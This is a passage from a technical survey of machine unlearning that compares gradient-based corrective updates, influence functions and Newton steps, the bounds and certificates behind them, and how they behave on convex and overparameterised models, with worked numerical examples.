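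Random noise can hide such traces. Before training, the company draws a random vector b and adds the term b · θ to the loss. Suppose that after a removal, the gradient of this noisy retraining objective at the updated model is u. Replacing b with b − u would make this gradient zero, so the updated model is exactly the one that retraining with noise b − u would have produced. If b and b − u are almost equally likely, an observer can barely tell the updated model from a retrained one.

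This turns a bound on the gradient residual u into a guarantee. Let ε′ be a proven upper bound on the length of u. If the density of b is proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/ε′), a shift of length ε′ changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, and the guarantee holds with δ = 0. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation has to be cε′/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)), so the noise is proportional to the residual bound.

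The company has to add b before it knows what it must remove, so this method can't certify a model that is already in service. Neel and colleagues instead add noise to the weights whenever they publish a model, both after training and after each update. With one step per request, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 1,100 G/(αN) for every weight, which is 550 times the maximum distance one removal can move the minimum. With ten steps per request, the standard deviation drops to about 38 G/(αN).

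Even with a more accurate update, certification lowers the model's accuracy. *Certified Data Removal* uses a Newton step, which involves the inverse Hessian, to remove images from a scene classifier. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. When Warnecke and colleagues tested the corrective update on logistic regression with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, accuracy already dropped quickly when 20 or fewer features changed. They also set the noise from the residuals of 100 sampled removals rather than from a proven limit, so a removal with a larger residual than any in the sample could break the guarantee.

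### A bound that is lowest for no update at all

Warnecke and colleagues do prove limits on the residual, for changes to features. Let m be the number of changed examples, S the sum of the largest changes to each feature, and γ_z a limit on how fast an example's gradient changes with its features. For the corrective update they show that

‖∇J(θ_new)‖ ≤ (1 + τγN) γ_z S m.

For the influence update, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, their bound is

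‖∇J(θ_new)‖ ≤ γ_z² γ″ S² m² / λ²,

where γ″ limits how fast the curvature changes and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The bound for the corrective update grows with τ and is lowest at τ = 0, when the company leaves the model unchanged. At the recommended τ = 1/(γN), it is twice as high. The bound therefore limits the harm the step can do but doesn't show that the step helps. A certificate based on this bound would need twice as much noise as one for the uncorrected model. Warnecke and colleagues observe that with τ = 0 their theorem reduces to differential privacy, in which the training noise alone protects every record and no removal is necessary.

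The problem lies in the last line of their proof. Just before it they have the exact expression

∇J(θ_new) = (I − τH)(g_C − g_F),

where H is the Hessian at a point between the old and new parameters. They then replace the size of I − τH by 1 + τγN. That would be reasonable if the curvature could be negative, but they have already assumed a convex loss. With curvature between α and β, the contraction argument gives 1 − τα for any τ up to 2/(α + β), and this factor is below 1.

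So the theory supports the corrective update, but only by a small margin. For logistic regression with 10,000 examples, γ = 1/4, λ = 1 and τ = 1/2,501, the published factor is almost 2 and the sharper factor is 0.9996. A certificate based on the sharper factor would need 0.04 per cent less noise than with no update. With a stronger penalty of λ = 100 and τ = 1/2,600, the reduction is about 4 per cent. Actual residuals can fall much further, from 1.41 to 0.90 in the two-weight example, but a worst-case certificate can't use that larger drop to reduce the noise.

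The bound for the influence update is also missing a factor of N. The proof sums the change in curvature over every example in the corrected dataset but counts only the changed ones. The corresponding proof in *Certified Data Removal* counts them all. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, restoring the factor makes the bound 10,000 times as high, which matters to anyone setting the noise from the formula.

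### How many examples can change

In these bounds, the corrective update's error grows linearly with the number of changed examples, and the influence update's error grows with the square of that number. *Certified Data Removal* finds the same quadratic growth when one Newton step removes a batch. If the method removes the examples one by one and recomputes the Hessian each time, the error grows only linearly.

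Warnecke and colleagues also split a removal of 100 features into ten smaller updates. This greatly reduced the gradient residual, especially on their two datasets with few features, but improved accuracy only slightly. Their theorem doesn't explain the gain for the corrective update, because the bounds for ten updates, each making a tenth of the changes, add up to the original bound. The gain more likely comes from recomputing the gradient after each update, using the model's new parameters.

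The number of examples is a crude measure of the size of a change. The distance between the old model and the retrained one is at most ‖g_C − g_F‖/α. A company can compute ‖g_C − g_F‖ from the affected records before it changes anything. By this measure, reversing the labels of well-fitted examples is a much larger change than deleting them, as in the earlier logistic regression example.

Unusual examples also affect the model more. When *Certified Data Removal* ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by the size of the update needed to remove them, oddly shaped digits came first and typical ones last. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves that the original and retrained models are close if the retrained model predicts the removed data well, as with the photograph of an ordinary cat.

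### Random batches and non-convex losses

Neel and colleagues assume that each step uses all the data. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the guarantee to steps on small random batches. For strongly convex losses, they prove that continuing to train the model on the retained data gives certified unlearning if the removed share of the data is below 1/(6B + 1), where B measures how much the batch gradients vary. B is at least 1, so the share has to be below about 14 per cent. The required noise falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a minimum that depends on the learning rate.

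Their analysis also shows why strong convexity matters. If two training runs start from the same parameters, one with the removed data and one without, the removed data push the runs slightly apart at each step. The effect of earlier pushes fades when the loss is strongly convex, but the pushes add up when it is only convex. When the loss is non-convex, the gap can grow exponentially, so the final parameters may be a poor starting point for a correction.

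Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back to an earlier point instead. If the original training took T steps, they load the parameters saved after T − K steps, take K steps on the retained data and add Gaussian noise. This gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for smooth non-convex losses with bounded gradients. When m is much smaller than N, the noise is roughly proportional to

(m/N) [(1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K],

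where η is the learning rate and β still limits the curvature. At K = T the method is full retraining and needs no noise.

Under this guarantee, a single step barely reduces the noise. With T = 1,000 and ηβ = 0.01, going from K = 0 to K = 1 reduces it by about one part in two million, and halving it takes about 930 steps, nearly a full retraining. This is a worst-case bound, and real networks may behave much better, but it provides practically no certificate for a one-step correction of a non-convex model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) lists gradient ascent and descent-ascent among the uncertified methods it tests. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* is an exception, but its proofs require much narrower assumptions.

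If nobody saved the earlier parameters, Mu and Klabjan's method can reconstruct them by running training backwards. This resembles gradient ascent on the full dataset, but it uses the gradient at the earlier point, which the method must solve for. For example, with the loss ½θ² and a learning rate of 0.1, one descent step takes θ from 1 to 0.9. An ordinary ascent step from there gives 0.99, whereas solving θ − 0.1θ = 0.9 gives exactly 1.

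Other recent guarantees concern the losses, not the retrained model. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) keeps only the part of the ascent step that is perpendicular to the retained gradient, so the retained loss does not rise to first order. At an exact optimum without a penalty, the removed and retained gradients point in opposite directions, so that part is zero. The method can then make progress only through an optional descent step on the retained data.

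Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, look for the step of length at most R that raises the loss on the removed data by at least Q with the least harm to the retained data. At the same kind of optimum, their solution is a descent step of length R on the retained data, which is the corrective update with a different rule for its size. The guarantee is again only first-order, and the user has to supply both R and Q. To match retraining, Q would have to equal the rise in loss on the removed data that retraining causes.

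## One step on models that fit their training data perfectly

The convex guarantees rely on a single minimum at a finite distance, which a large neural network trained without a penalty may not have. Such a network can often fit every training example with many different parameter vectors. Two papers from 2025 study one step on such a model and reach results that at first seem contradictory. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi) proves that a single ascent step can come very close to a solution for the retained data alone. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai) proves that the same step does nothing.

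### Margins and the KKT conditions

Melamed and colleagues study classifiers with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. The sign of the model's output f(θ, x) is its prediction, and the product q = y f(θ, x) is the example's margin. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^−q), approaches zero as q grows but never reaches it.

In a linear model, doubling the weights doubles the output. The same holds for the two-layer networks in the paper, where only the first layer trains. So once such a model classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. Without a penalty on their size, the weights grow forever and the loss has no minimum.

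The direction of the weights does settle, however. If training takes infinitesimally small steps and the loss gets low enough, the direction converges to a candidate solution of the max-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every training example i.

These are the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The candidates are the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order test for an optimum under constraints. Here the conditions require all margins to be at least 1, and they require numbers a_i ≥ 0 such that

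θ = Σ a_i y_i ∇f(θ, x_i),

with a_i = 0 for any example whose margin is above 1. The trained weights are therefore a weighted sum of the examples' output gradients, and only the examples exactly on the margin contribute. In a linear model ∇f(θ, x_i) is simply x_i, and there is one KKT point, the true optimum. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, can have many KKT points, and some of them are not optimal.

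In practice, training stops before reaching an exact KKT point, so the paper works with approximate ones. For these, the error in the equation above may have length up to ε, and a_i(q_i − 1) may be as large as δ. These are unrelated to the ε and δ in the privacy guarantee. An unlearning method succeeds if, for any single example removed, the new weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ω with some approximate KKT point for the retained data. Cosine similarity ignores the length of θ, which only scales the outputs.

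Every retrained model passes this test, but a network that passes may still differ from the retrained one because it may be close to a different KKT point. This problem doesn't arise for linear models.

### How an ascent step deletes one term

The slope of the logistic loss at margin q is −1/(1 + e^q). Ascent on a removed example r therefore changes the weights by

−τ/(1 + e^(q_r)) · y_r ∇f(θ, x_r).

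This is a multiple of example r's term in the weighted sum. With τ = a_r(1 + e^(q_r)), the step cancels that term exactly and leaves the terms of all retained examples unchanged.

Three inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, all with label 1, have max-margin weights (1, 1, 1). Deleting the third term gives (1, 1, 0), which is the max-margin solution for the other two inputs. If training has continued until all the margins are 10, the weights are (10, 10, 10), and deleting the third term requires τ = 10(1 + e^10), or about 220,000. That is about ten billion times the rate that Warnecke and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

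The earlier identity between ascent and a step of retraining doesn't explain this, because it requires a total gradient of zero. In the three-input example, descent on the retained data would raise the first two weights and leave the third unchanged, while ascent lowers only the third. Both steps turn the weights towards (1, 1, 0), but they are at right angles to each other.

Both arguments apply when training includes a squared-length penalty of strength λ. Training then has a finite optimum, where λθ* = −Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*), so the weights are again a weighted sum of example gradients. Ascent with τ = 1/λ deletes the terms of all the removed examples at once, whatever their margins. In a linear model with inputs at right angles, 1/λ is also one over the curvature in the direction of a removed input, because only the penalty supplies curvature there. Without a penalty, removing several examples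 generally takes a separate rate for each, as Melamed and colleagues use when they extend their theorems to batches.

If the inputs are not quite at right angles, deleting a term also changes the margins of the retained examples. In a linear model, the margin of example t changes by up to a_r|x_r · x_t|. The proof for linear models bounds this change, then rescales the weights slightly so that every margin is at least 1 again.

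In a ReLU network, even a small change in the weights can switch hidden units on or off for retained examples, which changes the gradients in the KKT equation. The proof therefore constructs a second set of weights by adding just enough of each retained input back to each affected unit to restore the original pattern of active units. These repaired weights are an approximate KKT point, and the updated weights are close to them. The company never has to compute the repaired weights, because they are used only in the proof.

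### How close to right angles the data must be

The paper's experiment uses 10 random points in 1,000 dimensions and two-layer networks with 400 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues removed one point with steps from 0 to 1.5 times the correct size and averaged the results over ten networks. Steps far from the correct size left a larger error ε in the KKT equation for the retained data. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, steps of 0.5 and 1.5 times the correct size would be equally bad, because each would leave half of the deleted term, with opposite signs.

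The theorem does not cover this experiment. For N training examples and h hidden units, it requires every pair of inputs to have an inner product of at most c/(4Nh), where c is at most 0.01. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the paper bounds the inner products by 1.1 ln(d)/√d. With 10 points and 10 hidden units, this bound meets the requirement once d reaches about 1.5 trillion. With the experiment's 400 hidden units, d must reach about four quadrillion.

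The Gaussian bound is somewhat loose, but not enough to explain the difference. In 1,000 dimensions a typical inner product is about 0.03, which is 50,000 times the limit for 400 units. Even the linear theorem, which has no factor h and allows c up to 0.1, would need about 60 million dimensions for 10 points. The experiment therefore suggests that the step works well outside the conditions the proof requires, which is plausible because an overlap of 0.03 changes the retained margins by only about 3 per cent. But the experiment is very small and uses random data. Ordinary images overlap much more, because pixel values are not negative and any two images with bright areas in the same place have a sizeable inner product.

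The success criterion also becomes easier to meet as the dataset grows. With N inputs of equal length at right angles to each other, leaving the model unchanged gives a cosine similarity of √((N − 1)/N) with the correct answer. This is 0.949 for 10 examples and 0.99999 for 50,000, and it falls short of 1 by about 0.5/N. For ReLU networks, the theorem allows a shortfall of 82c/N, which is 0.82/N if c is 0.01. It guarantees a better result than doing nothing only if c is below about 0.006, which requires inputs even closer to right angles.

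Melamed and colleagues also prove that, for data from two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels, the network classifies new points as reliably after the step as before it. Each training point in a cluster pushes the predictions for that cluster in the right direction, so losing one has little effect. This result is not evidence that the step removes a point's influence, because the original network has the same guarantee.

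### When every loss gradient is zero

Block and colleagues consider losses that reach their minimum when the output equals the label exactly. Squared error, ½(f(θ, x) − y)², is the usual example. Their theorem covers every update of the form

θ_new = θ* − P_R g_R + P_F g_F + noise,

where g_R and g_F are the loss gradients on the retained and removed data, P_R and P_F are any matrices without negative curvature (positive semi-definite), and the noise has mean zero. If both matrices are multiples of the identity, this is a descent-ascent step. If P_F is an inverse Hessian, it is the influence update.

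If the model fits every example exactly, each example's loss is at its minimum and has a gradient of zero. Both g_R and g_F are therefore zero, so the update returns the old model plus noise, for any step size and any choice of matrices.

The result matters because the old model still reflects the removed data. Suppose a linear model without a constant term has two weights and two training examples. The retained input (1, 0) has label 1, and the removed input (1, 1) has label 3. The weights (1, 2) fit both exactly. After the removal, the retained data give no reason for a second weight other than zero. But the loss gradients on both examples are zero at (1, 2), so a step along them leaves the second weight at 2.

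Low loss on the retained data is therefore not enough to define success, because the old model already has the lowest possible loss on that data. Block and colleagues instead define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, where "simplest" can mean having the shortest parameter vector. In the example, that vector is (1, 0).

For linear regression, the definition agrees with retraining. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so when it converges, it reaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Deep networks have no such general guarantee, so the simplest model may differ from the one the company's own training procedure would have produced.

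### Moving without changing the retained predictions

For squared error, the loss gradient on an example is (f − y)∇f. At an exact fit the first factor is zero, but the output gradient ∇f usually isn't. It still shows which changes in the parameters would alter the prediction. The method of Block and colleagues uses the output gradients on the retained data and looks for a change Δ with

∇f(θ*, x_i) · Δ = 0 for every retained example i.

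A parameter change perpendicular to all the retained output gradients leaves the retained predictions unchanged to first order. Among such changes, the method picks one that shortens the parameter vector θ*. It splits θ* into a part in the span of those gradients and a part perpendicular to them, then shrinks the perpendicular part. The amount of shrinkage is a hyperparameter.

In the example with two weights, the only retained input is (1, 0), so the perpendicular part of the weights is (0, 2), and removing it leaves (1, 0). This projection gives the exact answer for any linear model that fits its data, however much the inputs overlap. Deleting a term, as the ascent step does in the max-margin case, would fail here. The weights are 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, 0), and deleting the first term leaves (−1, 0), which predicts −1 for the retained example instead of 1.

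The projection never uses the removed data, but it needs output gradients on the retained data, so a company that has already deleted its old training set can't use the projection.

For networks, the constraint is accurate only near θ*, so the size of the change must be controlled. Block and colleagues construct a two-layer linear network in which an uncontrolled change satisfies the constraint but produces a model that outputs zero for every input, including the retained one. They prove that, with suitable restrictions on which layers may change, the method reaches the simplest predictor for linear networks of any depth. For two-layer networks with non-linear units, they prove only that the result fits the retained data and has no more active units than retained examples.

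Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, departs further from a single step by alternating the projection, computed on small batches, with ordinary descent on the retained data. In one test, they trained a network on 50 points from a sine curve and five poisoned points with the label 1.5, then applied each method to remove the effect of the poison. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve.

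| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on removed data | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on retained data | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Descent-ascent | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG comes closest to the curve each time. But Block and colleagues chose every method's settings using its distance from the curve on the first five trials, which a company that doesn't know the true curve could not do. The curve also isn't quite the right target, since a network retrained on 50 points would miss it in places too.

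Ascent had an effect in this test, even though under the theorem it should have none. Training rarely reaches a gradient of exactly zero, and here the gradient was only close to zero. All methods in the experiment used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a full-sized step. The theorem allows for rescaling by a fixed matrix, but such rescaling leaves a gradient of exactly zero unchanged.

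In another test, the retained images showed the digits 0 and 1 each in its own colour, and the removed images had the colours swapped. A retrained network would rely on colour, the easier cue. With access to 1 per cent of the retained data, MinNorm-OG got the original network to classify by colour with 100 per cent accuracy in five epochs (median of five trials). Descent-ascent reached 90 per cent after five epochs and 100 per cent after eight, so loss gradients were evidently still useful on this classifier.

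### Why the loss function decides

The two theorems concern different losses, so they don't conflict. The slope of the logistic loss is about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and a large enough τ can compensate for that. But the slope of the squared error is exactly zero at an exact fit, so no τ can compensate.

The leftover gradient of the logistic loss also has a consistent direction. However well the model fits an example, a larger margin would still lower the loss, so ascent always reduces the margin. With squared error, ascent pushes the output further from the label, on whichever side it is already on. If training used momentum or a large learning rate, the output may have ended up on either side by chance, and a huge τ would amplify that chance error.

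A small penalty restores the gradient for squared error too, because it stops the model just short of an exact fit. If the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each label y contributes a weight of y/(1 + λ), and ascent on a removed example with τ = 1/λ brings its weight to exactly zero. If λ is 0.001, τ is 1,000. The required rate grows without limit as λ shrinks, and Block and colleagues describe the limiting case, λ = 0.

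Rounding can also make the gradient of the logistic loss exactly zero. Software often computes this gradient as the predicted probability minus the label, with labels 0 and 1. In 32-bit precision, the probability rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, so the gradient for an example with label 1 becomes zero. A classifier trained for long enough can therefore have zero gradients on its training data, like a regression model with an exact fit.

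Experiments on wide classifiers confirm that a model can fit all its training labels and still unlearn. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers of different widths and counted a network as overparameterised if it misclassified fewer than 0.1 per cent of its training images. The methods usually worked best on these networks, with large gains in privacy or bias removal for a modest loss of accuracy. They changed predictions close to the removed images and left most others unchanged, which was harder to do in narrower networks.

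All these networks used cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss, so their gradients were small but not zero. Alon and Dar tuned every method separately for each width. Their results show that removal from such networks is possible, but not that one step is enough. Their measure of bias removal rewards wrong answers on the removed images, even where a retrained network would classify those images correctly.

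### Corrected data still supply a gradient

The theorem of Block and colleagues is about deletion. If corrected data replace the removed examples, g_F is still zero at an exact fit, but g_C usually isn't, because the model has never fitted the new values. The corrective update is then descent on the corrected data alone, θ_new = θ* − τg_C.

In the example with two weights, suppose the customer corrects the label of (1, 1) from 3 to 1. The retrained weights are again (1, 0). The model still predicts 3, so g_C = 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2). The retraining loss falls most at τ = 0.4, which gives new weights of (0.2, 1.2). The distance to the retrained model falls from 2 to about 1.44, and the retraining loss falls from 2 to 0.4. However, the prediction for the retained example drops from the correct value of 1 to 0.2, because the two inputs overlap and the step changes both weights.

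Corrections also avoid the very large rates that deletion needs under logistic loss. In the earlier logistic regression example, reversing a label moved the parameters 20 times as far as deleting the example. At a margin of 10, the factor is about 22,000. This favours replacing the digits of a memorised telephone number over deleting the emails that contain it.

An invented correction can supply a gradient when deletion has none, but the new label then determines the result. If the replacement label for the input (1, 1) were 2 instead of 1, retraining would give the weights (1, 1), and the second weight would reflect an invented value. Only the label 1 leads to the same model as deletion, because the model retrained without the removed example predicts 1 for that input. Choosing the right replacement therefore requires the retrained model's prediction, which is the missing targets problem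 again.

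## Influence functions and reconstructed training steps

The corrective update requires a search for the step size τ. Two other methods calculate the step size instead. An influence function estimates where the minimum of the loss moves when the data change. A reconstruction of training estimates how much each removed example changed the weights, and reverses those changes.

### The influence update

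Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how strongly an estimate depends on one observation. Warnecke and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang with bringing them to general attention in machine learning. Their own second update starts from the same reweighted objective L_ε as the corrective update. This time they use the fact that the gradient of L_ε is zero at its minimum θ* + Δ:

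0 = ∇L(θ* + Δ; D) + ε[g_C(θ* + Δ) − g_F(θ* + Δ)].

Each gradient at θ* + Δ is roughly its value at θ* plus its Hessian times Δ. Let H be the Hessian of the original objective, and H_C and H_F the Hessians of the loss on the corrected and the removed data. If training reached a minimum, ∇L(θ*; D) is zero, which leaves

0 ≈ ε(g_C − g_F) + [H + ε(H_C − H_F)]Δ.

For a tiny ε, the change Δ is tiny too, so one can ignore the term that multiplies them. Solving for Δ and then setting ε to 1 gives the influence update:

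θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹(g_C − g_F).

The corrective update replaces H⁻¹ in the influence update with τI, so it ignores differences in curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 1, the influence update reaches the retrained model exactly, but the corrective update cannot do so for any value of τ.

### Which Hessian to invert

The derivation drops a term because ε is tiny and then sets ε to 1. Keeping that term gives a different matrix, H_R = H + H_C − H_F, the Hessian of the retraining objective. The update θ* − H_R⁻¹(g_C − g_F) is one step of Newton's method, which moves to the minimum of the quadratic function that matches the objective's slope and curvature at θ*. If the loss is quadratic, this step reaches the retrained model however much data the company removes. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* inverts H_R, so it can remove data from a least-squares regression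 exactly and without noise. It also calls its step an influence function, so the term can refer to a step that uses either Hessian.

In the earlier example, θ* is 4, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and removing the 10 should give 2. The gradient of the removed point is −6. The influence update uses the curvature of the full data, which is 4, and gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. The Newton step uses the curvature of the retained data, which is 3, and gives 4 − 6/3 = 2. If the 10 is replaced by a 2 instead, the curvature stays at 4 because there are still four points. The gradient of the corrected data at θ* is 8, so the influence update is also exact, giving 4 − 8/4 = 2.

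When one example with inputs x is removed from a linear regression, the update that uses the full-data Hessian H covers a fraction 1 − h of the distance to the retrained model. Here h = x · H⁻¹x is the example's leverage, which measures how far it determines its own prediction. Each of the four numbers has leverage 1/4. In a mean of 50,000 numbers, each has leverage 1/50,000, so the choice of Hessian hardly matters.

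The choice between the full-data update and the Newton step matters a great deal for memorised details. Suppose a feature equals 1 in two records and 0 in all the others, those two records have label 1 and no other non-zero features, and the model uses squared error with a penalty of strength 0.1. Training gives the feature a weight of 2/2.1, or about 0.952. Without the two records, the weight would be zero. The full-data update lowers it only to 0.907, about 5 per cent of the way, because almost all the curvature in this direction comes from the removed records. The Newton step brings it to exactly zero. A telephone number that occurs in a handful of emails is much more like this feature than like one number in a mean of 50,000.

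Correcting labels instead of deleting records avoids the problem, because the Hessians of squared error and the logistic loss depend on the inputs and the weights but not on the labels. H and H_R are therefore the same matrix at θ*. If the company changes the two labels from 1 to 0, the full-data update also brings the weight to zero.

A Newton step is no longer exact if the curvature changes between the old model and the new one. Suppose a logistic model with only a constant term is trained on 100 examples, 80 of which have label 1. It predicts label 1 with a probability of 80 per cent. Removing 60 of those 80 examples leaves 20 of each label.

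| Model | Weight | Predicted probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.39 | 80% |
| Full-data influence update | 0.64 | 65% |
| One Newton step | −0.49 | 38% |
| Two Newton steps | 0.02 | 50% |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 50% |

The first Newton step overshoots because the loss curves more strongly near a probability of 50 per cent than near 80 per cent. The second step uses the gradient and curvature at the new weight and corrects almost all of the error.

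### Computing the step without the matrix

For p weights and N examples, building the Hessian takes on the order of Np² operations, inverting it takes on the order of p³, and storing it means keeping p² numbers. With about 2,000 weights this is easy, and a company can keep the inverse for later requests. *Certified Data Removal* builds the Hessian during training, so only the inversion remains when a request arrives. For the text model with 3.3 million parameters, the Hessian would fill about 44 terabytes in 32-bit precision.

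The update, however, requires only the product H⁻¹v, where v = g_C − g_F. Software can calculate Hv without forming H by taking the dot product of the gradient with v, then differentiating the result with respect to the weights while holding v fixed. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and calculating it takes about as much compute as calculating a few gradients.

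Warnecke and colleagues get from Hv to H⁻¹v with a series that Koh and Liang had also used. It starts with u₀ = v and repeats

u_j = v + (I − H)u_{j−1}.

In a direction with curvature 0.5, the multiplier of v goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is one over the curvature. With curvature 0.01 the limit is 100, and it takes about 460 terms to get within 1 per cent of it. The series diverges if any curvature is negative or above 2, so they first scale the loss down and add a small damping term d to every curvature. They estimate H from a small random batch in each round and average several runs to reduce the noise. They draw these batches from the original data in the text but from the corrected data in the pseudo-code. Using the corrected data would approximate the Newton step instead.

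Damping shortens the step in a direction with curvature h, making it proportional to 1/(h + d) instead of 1/h. If h and d are both 0.01, the weights move only half as far as they should. If d is much larger than every curvature, the matrix is close to dI, and the influence update is nearly the corrective update with τ = 1/d. The influence update was supposed to remove the need to choose τ, but for a large network it requires choosing d instead.

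The conjugate gradient method also needs only products Hv, but it uses the earlier directions to choose the next one and works better when curvature is uneven. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) used it for the Newton steps in a logistic regression with 300 weights and very uneven curvature in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. Gradient descent took more than 125 times as many arithmetic operations to meet the same limit on the gradient residual.

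### Why the estimates fail in neural networks

The derivation of the influence update assumes a strictly convex loss, a model at its exact minimum and a small change to the data. Neural networks violate the first two assumptions, and many removal requests violate the third. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) describes the resulting errors.

If the curvature is zero in some direction, H has no inverse. If it is negative, dividing by it moves the weights towards a maximum of the loss. Enough damping prevents both problems, but the damped step minimises the quadratic approximation plus (d/2)‖Δ‖², which penalises moving away from the current weights. The step therefore estimates the best model nearby. Estimating that model can be sensible when the goal is to learn which training examples a prediction depends on. But retraining may end in a different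 minimum that no expansion around θ* can find, as in Dolgova and colleagues' example.

Unfinished training adds a second error. If the gradient of the original objective is r instead of zero, the update leaves out a shift of H⁻¹r. When training in the mean example stopped early, at 1.44, the target was 2 or 0.555, depending on how long retraining runs. The gradient on the removed data is −8.56 at that point. Dividing it by the retained curvature of 3 and adding the result to 1.44 gives −1.41, far below both targets. A Newton step that uses the whole gradient on the retained data reaches 2 exactly, but it requires a pass through those data. Even a small leftover gradient matters in flat directions, since a gradient of 0.001 divided by a curvature of 0.001 moves the weight by 1.

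Removing a large group of examples causes errors even in convex models, because the full-data formula adds up the effects of the individual examples. In the rare-feature example, removing one of the two records lowers the weight from 0.952 to 0.909, since the other record still supports it. Removing both lowers it to zero, a change 22 times as large. Warnecke and colleagues say their method works for changes to hundreds of features and thousands of labels, but not to millions of data points.

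Substitutes for the Hessian that need less computation have a mixed record. One is the Fisher information matrix, which can be computed from gradients alone and never has negative curvature. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Fisher-based method by removing a random 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images from ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Test accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the retrained model's, but the success rate of a membership inference attack on the removed images differed from the retrained model's by about 25 points, and the method took seven times as long as retraining. Liu and colleagues also report results for LCODEC, which updates only a selected subset of the parameters. Using it to remove 0.5 per cent of the data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits reduced accuracy by more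 than 10 per cent. That model is convex, so the drop must come from the approximation itself.

### How many Newton steps a large model needs

The older theoretical case for a single Newton step assumes far more examples than weights. In a linear regression without a penalty, the leverages of all N examples add up to the number of weights, p, so the average leverage is p/N. With 300 weights and 1,200 examples, the average is 0.25, and every example has a noticeable effect on the model.

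Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, study models in which p grows in proportion to N. They conclude that removing even one example takes at least two Newton steps if the certified model is to predict well. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, later conclude that one step is enough. They attribute the difference to the privacy standard, which is ε-certifiability in the earlier paper and a standard designed for Gaussian noise in theirs.

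The noise described in the section on certificates shows how this can happen. With δ = 0, the typical length of the noise vector grows in proportion to the number of weights, p, while with Gaussian noise it grows with √p. For 10,000 weights, the two lengths differ by a factor of about 100, apart from constants. A second Newton step shrinks the error that the noise has to hide, which makes up for the stricter standard of δ = 0. So the papers don't really disagree about how close one step comes to the retrained model.

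Those results concern one batch of removals from a freshly trained model. Shang and colleagues extend the analysis to requests that arrive one after another until a fixed share of the data has been removed. The number of steps per request then depends on what the company may keep and what the certificate covers.

| What the company keeps between requests | Certificate for each published model | Certificate for the whole sequence |
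|---|---|---|
| The weights before it added noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy weights | 2 | 3 |

If only the noisy weights are kept, the next removal starts further from its target and needs another step. Shang and colleagues prove that their method cannot use fewer steps in the worst case. In one experiment, they removed 300 of 1,200 examples from a logistic regression under the strictest of the four conditions. At the last removal, the average distance to the retrained model was about 2.8 before the first Newton step, 0.12 after it and 0.00002 at the end.

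The theorems assume a strongly convex loss, Gaussian inputs and a sufficiently large dataset. In a separate test with the badly conditioned data, 14 of 3,000 removals were still above the residual limit after three steps and needed gradient descent to finish. Like Neel and colleagues' method, this one needs all the retained data at every step.

### Leaving out the inverse Hessian

Liu and colleagues derive gradient ascent from the influence function. They ask which new example, if added to the training data, would cancel the effect of a removed one. In the influence formula, both effects contain the same inverse Hessian, so it drops out, and the new example only needs a gradient opposite to that of the removed example. They then take an ordinary gradient step for the new example without constructing it, which amounts to ascent on the removed example.

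Adding the opposite example to the data and retraining would shift the weights by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ times a gradient, but a single gradient step replaces H⁻¹ with the step size η. The argument therefore justifies the direction of the corrective update only to the extent that H⁻¹ resembles a multiple of the identity.

They add descent on all the retained data to the same step to keep ascent from damaging the model. At an exact optimum without a penalty, this only doubles the learning rate, by the identity between ascent and retraining. On a real network, it also continues the original training slightly. They also add α‖∇ℓ(z, θ)‖ to the loss of each example z during the original training, which discourages large gradients on single examples and so limits the damage an ascent step can do. But a small gradient does not imply a small influence. In the example with the rare feature, the two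 records each have a gradient of only −0.048, although together they account for the entire weight.

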